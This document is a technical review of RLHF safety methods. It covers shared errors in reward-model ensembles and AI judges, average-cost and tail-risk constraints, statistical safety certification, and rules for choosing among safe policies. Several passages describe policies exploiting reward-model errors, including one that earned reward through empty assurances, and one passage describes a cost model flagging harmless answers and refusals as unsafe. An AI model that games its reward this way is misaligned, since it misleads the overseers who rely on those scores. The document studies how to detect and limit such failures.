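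For the best of 100 candidates, the bound is about 1.36 when five models have uncorrelated errors and 2.50 when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. On average, the quality lost by not choosing the truly best candidate is at most twice the bound.

These are upper bounds, and the actual damage can be much smaller. In simulations with normally distributed errors, across 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the average overestimate was at most 56% of its bound and the average loss of quality at most 12% of its bound.

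The effect of reward errors is harder to bound in training than when picking from a fixed list, because the policy changes in response to the scores and can move towards responses with larger errors. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how much this effect depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. Under the exact formula for the best policy, an error of n points multiplies a response's relative probability by e^(n/β). A score that is 2 points too high therefore multiplies it by about 7 with β = 1 and about 55 with β = 0.5. Averaging an ensemble's scores does not reduce the error if every member makes it.

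### How independent real models are

Afrin and Shihab also audited an ensemble of four real reward models from three families. Its effective size was about 1.5, with errors measured against a separate reward model. Two small language models each generated 32 candidate responses per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, the ensemble reduced the overestimate for the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. Quality loss fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The audit used only one set of four models, so some of the difference may reflect which models were in it.

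Another audit used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and tried every combination of five reward models. Moving from one model to five raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points. With all five, choosing by mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, although about 37% had one among their 32 candidates. The minimum and the variance-based rules reached 10.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the audit provides little evidence about stronger generators.

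Language models that act as judges can also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gave the panel an effective size of 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Across three datasets, the same measure gave human annotators an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8.

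All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may be matters of interpretation, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people were divided.

Disagreement was still informative. When all nine judges agreed, they were correct 90.9% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority was correct only about 63% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been correct 99.99% of the time when unanimous, so agreement among these judges was some evidence of correctness, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent ones.

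### Evidence from outside the ensemble

To measure shared error, developers need an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks answers, careful human ratings or a separate reward model. If the anchor is imperfect, its own error can look like shared error. Suppose the anchor's score is q + η, where η is its error. Subtracting that from a model's score leaves c + uⱼ − η, so the anchor's error appears in every model's measured error, just as the shared error c does. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance of the ensemble mean was 0.625, but measuring it against an anchor with an error variance of 1 gave 1.626.

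Their correction uses two anchors. If z is the error of the ensemble mean, the two measured errors are z − η₁ and z − η₂. Multiplying them gives

(z − η₁)(z − η₂) = z² − zη₁ − zη₂ + η₁η₂

The last three terms average zero if each anchor's error averages zero and is unrelated to the ensemble's error and to the other anchor's error. That leaves the average of z², the variance the developer wanted. In the simulation, this gave 0.623.

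The correction fails if the anchors share the ensemble's errors. Suppose both anchors overrate lists exactly as the ensemble does. Subtracting their scores then removes the shared error from the measurement, so five models with a correlation of 0.6 would appear to have an error variance of 0.08 instead of 0.68. Two reward models from different companies may therefore be poor anchors. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

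Good anchors are hardest to find for open-ended questions, where developers rely most on reward models. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models as anchors. The two ranked answers to mathematics problems somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended slightly towards opposite rankings.

Precise measurement also requires a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the guaranteed limit on the overestimate was no tighter than the range of the scale. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

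Preventing an exploit can take much less outside evidence. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run with a single evaluator, but gave the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable, and it declined only slightly when they reduced the share to 1%, perhaps because empty assurances no longer reliably earned a reward. Nobody has shown that 1% would be enough for qualities such as tact, which have no answer key.

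### Shared error in a Pareto set

Shared error can also distort a set of policies. Suppose policy C from the four-policy example gives long answers, and both reward models overrate its answers by 3 points. Its measured scores are (5, 5), but its true scores are (2, 2). If the scores of A, (9, 2), and D, (2, 9), are correct, A and D both dominate C. The two models agree exactly about C, and the minimum rule selects it. People who want a balanced compromise would probably choose it too.

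If the error were the same for every policy, the whole front would shift and the same policies would stay on it. Checks against a minimum score would still be unreliable, because a policy that appears to score 4 might really score 2. More often, the error depends on behaviour such as length or tone, so it shifts some policies' scores more than others. Policies that are truly dominated can then appear on the front and displace better ones.

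Choosing the most attractive policy from the set also tends to favour overrated ones. The bound √(2v · log K) applies again, where K is the number of policies and v is the variance, across policies, of the error in the overall score used to choose. If v is 0.68, the bound is 1.22 for three policies and 2.50 for 100. A larger set offers more choice but makes it more likely that errors determine which policy is chosen.

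Averaging over many prompts removes much of the random error in a policy's score, so v may be smaller for policies than for single responses, but errors linked to a policy's style remain. The bound also assumes that errors average zero across the policies, which is optimistic after training has pushed each policy towards high scores. The blind human comparisons suggested earlier would reduce this risk too. The same training can also favour policies whose harm the cost model underestimates.

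### When varied ensembles help

In a theoretical defence of ensembles, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as n grows, a policy trained on the average of n reward models earns a true reward approaching that of a policy trained on the true reward function. The bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. The proof assumes that the models are independent draws from a distribution whose average is exactly right, which means that c is zero in Afrin and Shihab's notation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave systematic errors to future work.

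That assumption is reasonable for errors that come from random seeds or small label samples, but much less so for errors that come from a shared starting network. Christian and colleagues traced the differences in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the pretrained networks, before any preference training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also lean slightly towards text from their own base model or its family. Mixing model families could average out some of these leanings.

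Using more varied models can therefore reduce error more than adding models. With σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.6 between the models' errors, going from five models to infinitely many reduces the error variance of the mean only from 0.68 to 0.60. Replacing the five with equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 0.44.

Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Developers who replace every member of an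 ensemble with a better model may therefore reduce each member's error while making the remaining errors more alike. They should measure the correlation on responses from the trained policy, since that is where the errors do damage.

Disagreement also helps developers find errors to correct. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to produce responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, then uses those responses to retrain the first model. The method requires a very low second score because a search for disagreement alone could find responses that all the models rate highly, but to different degrees. The search would still miss responses that both models overrate, so developers need people or exact checks to find those.

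## Does passing a learned safety threshold make a policy safe?

Developers usually rely on a learned cost model to rule out harmful policies, however they handle conflicting reward models. A policy can pass that check and still hurt people. Its average cost may be low even though some of its answers are harmful, people may later send prompts that differ from the test prompts, or the cost model may underestimate harm.

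### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use an example with two prompts and a cost limit of 0 to show the problem with averages. A policy's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10, and its answer to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy passes even though one of its answers is unsafe. They call this safety compensation. The earlier mixture that ran policy B in a quarter of conversations met its limit in the same way.

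Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), penalises only positive costs. It maximises

average of [r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y), 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the example, the penalised costs are 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so training still penalises the harmful answer. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier would fall here because the average cost is below the limit, but RePO's λ never falls. Each step raises it in proportion to the average positive cost until it reaches a cap. For answers within the limit, the training objective includes only the reward, so the policy gains nothing by making a safe answer more cautious.

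Without the cap, λ and the resulting penalty would grow without limit unless the policy stopped giving unsafe answers entirely. With a cap and a finite number of training steps, RePO can make unsafe answers rarer but can't guarantee there will be none.

In one experiment, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit, but nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The main experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

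| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
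| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama results are the fairer comparison, because the team trained every method on that model, whereas for Alpaca-7B it used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that others had released. On Llama, Safe RLHF's average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet 23% of its answers exceeded the limit, compared with about 9% for RePO. RePO's average reward was also slightly higher than the starting model's, while Safe RLHF's was lower.

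GPT-4 judged 28% of RePO's Alpaca answers unsafe, compared with 4% for the cost model, which had also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 was given partly different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. But the two judges also ranked the methods differently. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rated it less safe.

### Limits on the worst answers

Developers can also limit the cost of a policy's worst episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). If a robot has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten, its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR is 100.

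In tests on simulated navigation tasks, policies trained with standard safe-training methods had an average safety cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget in their worst 10% of episodes. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so an ordinary check of the average would have caught them. It would have missed one policy, whose average cost of 19 was within budget but whose average over the worst 10% of episodes (CVaR) was 139.

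For language models, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Imagine sorting each policy's answers from least to most harmful. If the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any position in the order, it exceeds any given level of harm no more often. Training can't easily enforce this directly, so their method, RAD, requires

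average over positions q of w(q) · max(cost_ref(q) − cost_new(q), 0) ≥ κ

The weights w(q) set how much each position counts. With equal weights, all answers count the same, and putting all the weight on the most harmful answers targets CVaR.

This requirement counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 2, while the new policy's have costs of −20 and 10. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 10, which meets the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used in their experiments. The worst answers have nevertheless become much more harmful, so this is another case of safety compensation. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted cost falls by at least κ if no position gets worse, and they say that deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training.

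In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cost model rated 97% of answers safe with CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF, 92% with equal weights and 88% with the weight concentrated near a single position. The CVaR policy had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so a developer comparing averages would have preferred Safe RLHF even though more of its answers were rated unsafe. The reward model also rated the CVaR policy less helpful.

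GPT-4o-mini then compared answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. It rated the CVaR version's answer better in 28.6% of cases, Safe RLHF's better in 24.9%, and the rest as ties. These rates varied by 7 or 8 points between training runs, so they are weak evidence of an improvement.

### Testing a policy before release

A limit enforced during training can fail on new prompts, because the policy may have adapted to the prompts it trained on. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a separate test. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

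1. Set aside some prompts for the test.
2. Train on the others under an inflated cost limit: average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ. K is larger when the training batches or the test set are small.
3. Run the trained policy on the test prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is at most τ, return the policy. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

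The upper bound is

average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m

where m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the error rate δ that the developer accepts. Suppose τ is 0, δ is 10%, and 4,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. The bound is about −0.1, so the policy passes. The same figures from only 100 answers give a bound of about 0.4, and the policy fails. Training under the inflated limit makes it likelier that the policy passes, but the guarantee comes entirely from the test.

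The team trained three models, and the cost model rated 97% to 99% of each one's answers safe. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, at a limit of 0 and an accepted error rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in 30 trials would be only about 4%. But every trained policy passed the test, so the trials include no example of it rejecting a bad one.

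With Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. There was one run for each limit. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. With Qwen2.5-3B, when both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 92% of the time.

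### What the guarantee covers

HC-RLHF can return a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit only if the upper bound on that cost does not. The bound must then be below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. So the chance of returning such a policy is at most δ.

A policy that passes a safety test with a 10% error rate does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being within the limit. If 100 developers each train and test a policy that is slightly over the limit, about ten policies will pass, all of them over the limit.

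The guarantee also requires that:

- the test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts people send after release;
- the average of the test costs roughly follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for a large test set.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, so prompts can change after release. The 2026 LARA paper, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, gives a similar warning about the prompts used to set the method's penalty.

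Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the cost model's average score. As with CSTRL, more data can't correct a cost model that underrates harm. In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) certify language models using scores from a jury of five AI judges. They state that the guarantee applies to the jury's score, "not directly to human safety". To extend it to real outcomes, they must also assume that the low end of the jury's scores is no more favourable than the truth, which more test data from the same jury cannot establish.

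Another problem with HC-RLHF is that Chittepu and colleagues trained its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. The proof is still correct, but without those labels a score of 0 has no particular connection to safety.

### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both the adjustable multiplier and the usual way of training cost models. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps the penalty weight fixed and maximises

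average reward − λ · max(average cost − τ, 0)

along with the usual KL penalty. They prove that a large enough λ keeps the best policy close to the limit. Leaving out the KL term, suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. A policy within the limit then scores at least 0. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε scores less than R − λε, which is at most 0 if λ is at least R/ε. The best policy therefore can't exceed the limit by more than ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, λ must be at least 100. The theorem allows rewards as low as −R, but in that case the argument needs a λ twice as large.

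This guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which neural network training may not reach. CS-RLHF also doesn't include a statistical test of the trained policy. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment. In one test, a λ of 30 kept every answer within the limit but made many of them much less helpful.

Safety compensation also remains possible in CS-RLHF, because it averages costs across answers before applying the penalty, whereas RePO discards negative costs first. CS-RLHF's costs lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much one safe answer can offset. But two answers with costs of 0.05 and 0.9 still average 0.475, below the 0.5 boundary between safe and unsafe. When CS-RLHF chooses among several finished answers, it avoids this problem by applying the penalty to each answer separately.

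The new cost model learns only from labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons between answers can push a safe answer's cost above 0, where answers count as unsafe. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their five-answer example, a safe answer that is slightly more harmful than another safe one ends up with a cost of about 0.1. But the example fixes the safer answer's cost at −0.9. In real training that cost could also fall, which would reduce the upward pressure on the other answer's cost.

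They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of trying to pick a lock.

The two cost models were used to classify the same 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy. The new model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. Safe RLHF's model classified only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. Both models were right about 91% of the time when they classified an answer as safe, but Safe RLHF's model classified as unsafe at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe.

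These figures are hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which a cost model from the Safe RLHF project passed about 91% of a Safe RLHF policy's answers. The teams used different prompts and may have converted scores into verdicts differently. Pandit and colleagues trained their model on only 2,500 examples they selected themselves, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere. But it also did much better than the older model on XSTest, an outside set of prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming.

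### When cost models disagree

Suppose a developer adds another cost model to the four-policy example, in which B is already excluded. The cost limit is 2. Cost model 1 gives A, C and D a cost of 1 each, while cost model 2 gives them costs of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, respectively.

| Policy | Cost model 1 | Cost model 2 | Average | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
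| D | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

If the developer averages the costs, A and C pass. If both cost models must place a policy within the limit, only A passes, and if one is enough, all three pass. The rule for combining costs can therefore also settle the conflict between the reward models. When only A passes, people whose preferences match reward model 2 get a policy which that model scores at 2, and nobody has compared their interests with anyone else's.

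The best rule for combining cost models depends on what they measure. If one scores privacy violations and the other scores dangerous advice, averaging lets a policy offset more of one harm with less of the other, so each harm needs its own limit. If both models estimate the same harm, averaging requires a common scale, whereas requiring the policy to pass both can work with a separate limit for each model. No way of combining the models helps when both make the same error.

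Requiring a policy to pass under both cost models can still miss harm when the models detect it in different answers. Suppose the limit on average cost is 3 and a policy gives two answers. Cost model 1 scores them 4 and 0, and cost model 2 scores them 0 and 4. The average is 2 under each model, so the policy passes both times. Taking the higher cost for each answer before averaging gives 4, so the policy fails. This stricter rule makes sense when each model is good at detecting harms that the other misses.

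Adding limits also makes a policy that meets them all more likely to fail testing. If such a policy has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it passes all three only 51% of the time. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* that a developer can test each limit at the full 5% error rate if a policy must pass every test, because a policy that breaks a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit.

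### When no useful policy passes

If cost model 2 gave A a cost of 2.1, no policy would pass under the rule that both models must agree. The developer could train a policy that refuses nearly every request, but even that policy might not pass if the cost model is poor. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Safe RLHF's cost model rated a refusal unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous and unethical".

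Tetteh and Fleming found that on some tasks, tightening the limits made policies useless before it made them safe. They tried four kinds of stronger constraint in 38 training runs on navigation tasks with many hazards. As the constraints tightened, reward fell towards zero, while the worst 10% of episodes still used several times the safety budget. On simulated running and hopping tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible only when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes were rare or achieved little.

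Developers must also decide what to release when a policy fails the test. HC-RLHF's proof counts "No Solution Found" as safe, and Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might then go back to a base model. That model may be less safe than the one that failed. In the RAD experiments, for example, the cost model rated only 55% of the starting model's answers safe. Before changing the limit or the fallback, developers should have people read the answers that caused the failure. If most are harmless, correcting the cost model is more important than correcting the policy.

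### Testing a whole set of policies

Returning a set gives errors more chances to occur. Suppose 20 policies are all truly over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the formula for independent tests:

chance of at least one wrong pass = 1 − (1 − δ)^N

With δ = 0.05 and N = 20, this is 64%. Tests that use the same prompts tend to go wrong together, which usually lowers the figure. But a policy that wrongly passes may be the one people choose, because harmful policies can score well on reward, as B did with 8 on both reward models.

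The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of policies tested. Testing each of the 20 policies at 0.25% keeps the chance of any wrong pass at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

A stricter test will fail more policies that are within the limit. Suppose the limit is 2, the standard deviation of the costs is 5, and there are 1,000 test prompts. A single policy tested at 5% passes if its measured average cost is below about 1.74. When 20 policies are each tested at 0.25%, the average must be below about 1.56, so a policy that measures 1.65 would pass if tested alone but fails as one of 20. Keeping the cutoff at 1.74 would take about 2.9 times as many prompts for 20 policies and about 5.6 times as many for 1,000, so the number of prompts needed rises slowly as the set grows.

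Other corrections can accept more policies than Bonferroni at the same overall error rate. Holm's method ranks policies by p-value, the probability of seeing a test cost that low if the policy were really over the limit. With three policies and an overall error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 5%/3, the next at most 5%/2 and the last at most 5%. P-values of 1%, 2% and 4% all pass, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the policy with the 1% p-value.

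Shihab and colleagues used Holm's method to choose among 24 language-model configurations. For each configuration, they used 4,000 prompts to propose a minimum score that at least 90% of its answers should reach, then tested the proposals on 2,500 new prompts. In 500 repeated trials, the proposal for the chosen configuration was correct 96.4% of the time, above the 95% target. The minimum they could certify was 1.5 points higher than with Bonferroni, on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2.4% of trials, the method chose no configuration.

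Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the error rate. The developer lists the policies in advance, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A mistake can happen only if the first over-limit policy on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance. *Learn then Test* (2021) points out that any order gives a valid guarantee, but a bad order can end the testing early and exclude good policies.

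Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use separate data to choose the order in which to test policies. They find the Pareto set on one half of the data, then test its members on the other half, starting with those most likely to pass. They count the limited risks as objectives, which keeps safe compromises such as C in the set, as in the four-policy example. People can use any policy that passes, or a random mixture of those that pass, without a new test. The team tried the method on settings that make text classifiers faster, so its value for chatbots is still untested.

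All these corrections require a fixed list of policies. A steerable network can represent an unlimited number of policies, so the developer must choose a finite set of settings to test and stop users from selecting others. Retraining after each failure and reusing the same test prompts also breaks the guarantee, because each attempt is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass.

Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, relax the assumption that test cases are independent and come from an unchanging source. They consider a stream of cases in which each case may depend on earlier ones, and limit the average risk that a policy faced along the way. If costs lie between 0 and B, their simplest test uses the p-value

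exp(−2N · (τ − measured average)² / B²)

for a measured average below τ. Suppose at most 10% of answers may be harmful, and 5% of 1,000 are. The p-value is 0.7%, so the policy passes on its own but fails a Bonferroni test with 20 policies.

Xu and Lu tested the method on forecasting, where every candidate policy can be tested on the same recorded events. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on which policy just replied, so a conversation recorded with one policy doesn't show how the others would have behaved. The certificate also covers only the stream already observed, and users may make more dangerous requests the next day.

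## Who chooses among the safe policies, and by what rule

Suppose policies A, C and D have all passed their safety tests. Their scores from the two reward models are (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9), and the safety limit gives no reason to prefer one to another. A person or a formula has to make the choice before, during or after training.

### Three times to choose

Developers who fix the preference weights before training choose without seeing any policies. Training then produces one policy, with no separate selection phase, according to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014). This works best when the weights have a clear meaning. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) notes that a weight is feasible to specify when both objectives share a unit, for example if economic losses can count as damage to public health. Two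 reward models rarely share a unit, so the weights between them are harder to specify.

If policymakers haven't settled on weights for the objectives in advance, the disease-control paper proposes that they choose a policy after seeing the options. Its tool finds the best policy for each of several sets of weights, simulates the results, and shows policymakers a range of likely costs for each option. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls this decision support.

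The guide also describes an interactive version, in which the agent learns about its environment and the user's preferences together. Peschl (2021) favours this in *Aligning AI with Human Norms* because training a whole set of policies may be infeasible, or unnecessary if people already have a good idea of what to prioritise.

### Asking questions during training

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, turn this idea into a method, multi-objective reinforced active learning. It starts with demonstrations from several experts and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer one reward function from each expert's behaviour. Training then repeats three steps:

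1. Take the average weights under the current belief about what the person wants, and train the policy with PPO on the resulting weighted sum.
2. Show a person two recordings of the policy's behaviour and ask which is better.
3. Use Bayes' rule and the Bradley-Terry formula to make weights that fit the answer more probable and the others less so.

MORAL picks questions whose answers are hard to predict. Suppose weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on reward 1 are equally likely, and the two recordings score like A and D. With a weight of 0.8, A's total is 7.6 and D's is 3.4. With a weight of 0.2, the totals swap. If the person picks the recording that scores like A, the probability of the 0.8 weight rises from 50% to 98.5%.

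If all scores were ten times smaller, the same answer would raise it only to 60%. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each learned reward by the total the matching expert's policy earns, so that a single answer doesn't rule out most of the weights just because the scores are large.

MORAL was tested in two small grid worlds. In Emergency, an agent could escort six lost people or fight a fire, and simulated answers to MORAL's questions favoured saving more people, with firefighting as the tie-breaker. After 25 questions, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for firefighting. After 1,000 questions, a standard method that learns a single reward model from comparisons saved 5.62 and scored 12.3. But MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and a hand-written reward for firefighting, so not all of the gap came from its questions.

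In Delivery, the agent had to divide its time between delivering packages, helping people and cleaning. With 25 answers from a simulated person, MORAL usually came close to the ratio that person wanted. Asking more questions improved the match only when MORAL chose them, and 50 random questions did worse than 25 chosen ones. The match got much worse when one answer in ten was random, which is a concern because real people are inconsistent.

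Peschl and colleagues also simulated a malicious person who always preferred the recording with more broken vases. The policy still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both experts had avoided vases and the person's answers could only change the relative weights of the experts' rewards. This protection fails if any of the learned rewards favours harm, so MORAL would still need a separate cost limit.

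MORAL also relies on a weighted sum, which never selects C from A, C and D. Someone who wanted C could answer every question honestly and still get A or D. The answers come from one person, so the method leaves open whose answers should count.

### Four rules for three policies

A developer who has the finished set can choose a policy by applying a formula to the scores. Suppose each user gets one policy, with no random mixing. Equal weights leave A and D tied, as before. Three other common rules choose C because it has the highest minimum score, the smallest maximum regret (the largest shortfall from the best available score) and the largest product of scores (25, against 18 for A and D).

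The apparent support for C depends on how each reward model's scores are expressed. The next table shows which policy each rule chooses after each of two changes to the scores that leave both models' rankings of the policies the same.

| Rule | Original scores | Model 1's scores × 10 | Model 2's scores + 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A and D tie | A | A and D tie |
| Highest minimum | C | D | A |
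| Smallest maximum regret | C | A | C |
| Largest product | C | C | A |

When model 1's scores are ten times larger, model 2 always gives the lower score, so the highest-minimum rule depends only on model 2's scores and picks D. The equal-weight rule mostly follows model 1, whose scores now make up most of the sum. Adding 20 to model 2's scores makes the products 198 for A, 125 for C and 58 for D.

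The added constant is the more worrying change, because a reward model fitted to comparisons has no meaningful zero. Its unit is meaningful, because the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 1 predicts that they prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 4.6 predicts 99%. But the gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care, so a rule that adds scores gives more influence to whichever group answers more consistently.

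### Softer rules

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, looked for a compromise between the sum and the minimum. They want zero to mean "no better or worse than doing nothing", and transform each score x before adding:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The rule turns a gain of 3 into 1.4 and a loss of 3 into −19, so no ordinary gain makes up for a serious loss. It scores policy C at 3.58 and policies A and D at 3.40 each. It still picks C when model 1's scores are multiplied by ten, but picks A when 20 is added to model 2's scores.

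In 2021, Smith and colleagues tested several such rules in four grid worlds, multiplying either the performance reward or the safety penalty by factors from 0.01 to 100. In a task with breakable bottles, the rule above scored 5.57 during learning at the original scale, 5.38 with the performance reward multiplied by 100, and −4.33 with the safety penalty multiplied by 100. No rule was best throughout, and the researchers left the choice of scale for future work.

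### Two repairs and what they depend on

Measuring each policy's gain over the reference policy gives the scores a common zero, because per-prompt constants cancel. If the reference policy scores (1, 1), the gains are (8, 1) for A, (4, 4) for C and (1, 8) for D, and the product rule chooses C.

The result then depends on the reference policy. If it scores (1, −6) instead, the gains are (8, 8), (4, 11) and (1, 15), and A has both the highest product and the highest minimum. That is an odd outcome if the models stand for two groups. Because the reference policy served group 2 badly, every new policy counts as a large gain for that group, and both rules select the policy that group 2 likes least. Subtracting the reference score also doesn't change the unit of a model's scores, so rules that are sensitive to multiplying those scores by a constant remain so.

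Another fix is to rescale each model's scores so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. C then scores about 0.43 on both models, while A scores (1, 0) and D scores (0, 1). Multiplying a model's original scores by a positive constant or adding a constant to them no longer affects the choice, and the three rules that selected C still select it.

But the choice depends on which policies set the range. Suppose the developer includes a bad policy that scores (2, −19). Model 2's range grows from 7 points to 28, so A, C and D score 0.75, 0.86 and 1 on it. All four rules now choose A, because the differences between these three scores have become small. Removing dominated policies before setting the range prevents this particular mistake. A developer could also set the range by reading answers and deciding which count as terrible and which as excellent, though that is a value judgement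 too.

### When the reward models stand for different people

If each reward model represents a person or a group, choosing among the safe policies resembles an election. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to adding up people's rewards because doubling one person's reward function can change the result without changing that person's preferences between policies. They use each person's ranking of the policies instead.

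Ranking every possible policy is infeasible, so the method represents each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. When policies may act at random, these points form a convex solid. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that the person likes no better than that one. A policy ranked at 90% is at least as good, for that person, as 90% of all policies.

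They adapt several rules to this setting:

- Quantile fairness makes the lowest rank that anyone gives the chosen policy as high as possible.
- The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total rank.
- Approval voting picks the policy that most people rank above some level, such as 90%.
- The proportional veto core gives a group with 60% of the people the power to veto 60% of the policies. One way to find such a policy is to let each of n people in turn strike out roughly 1/n of all policies, starting with those they like least.

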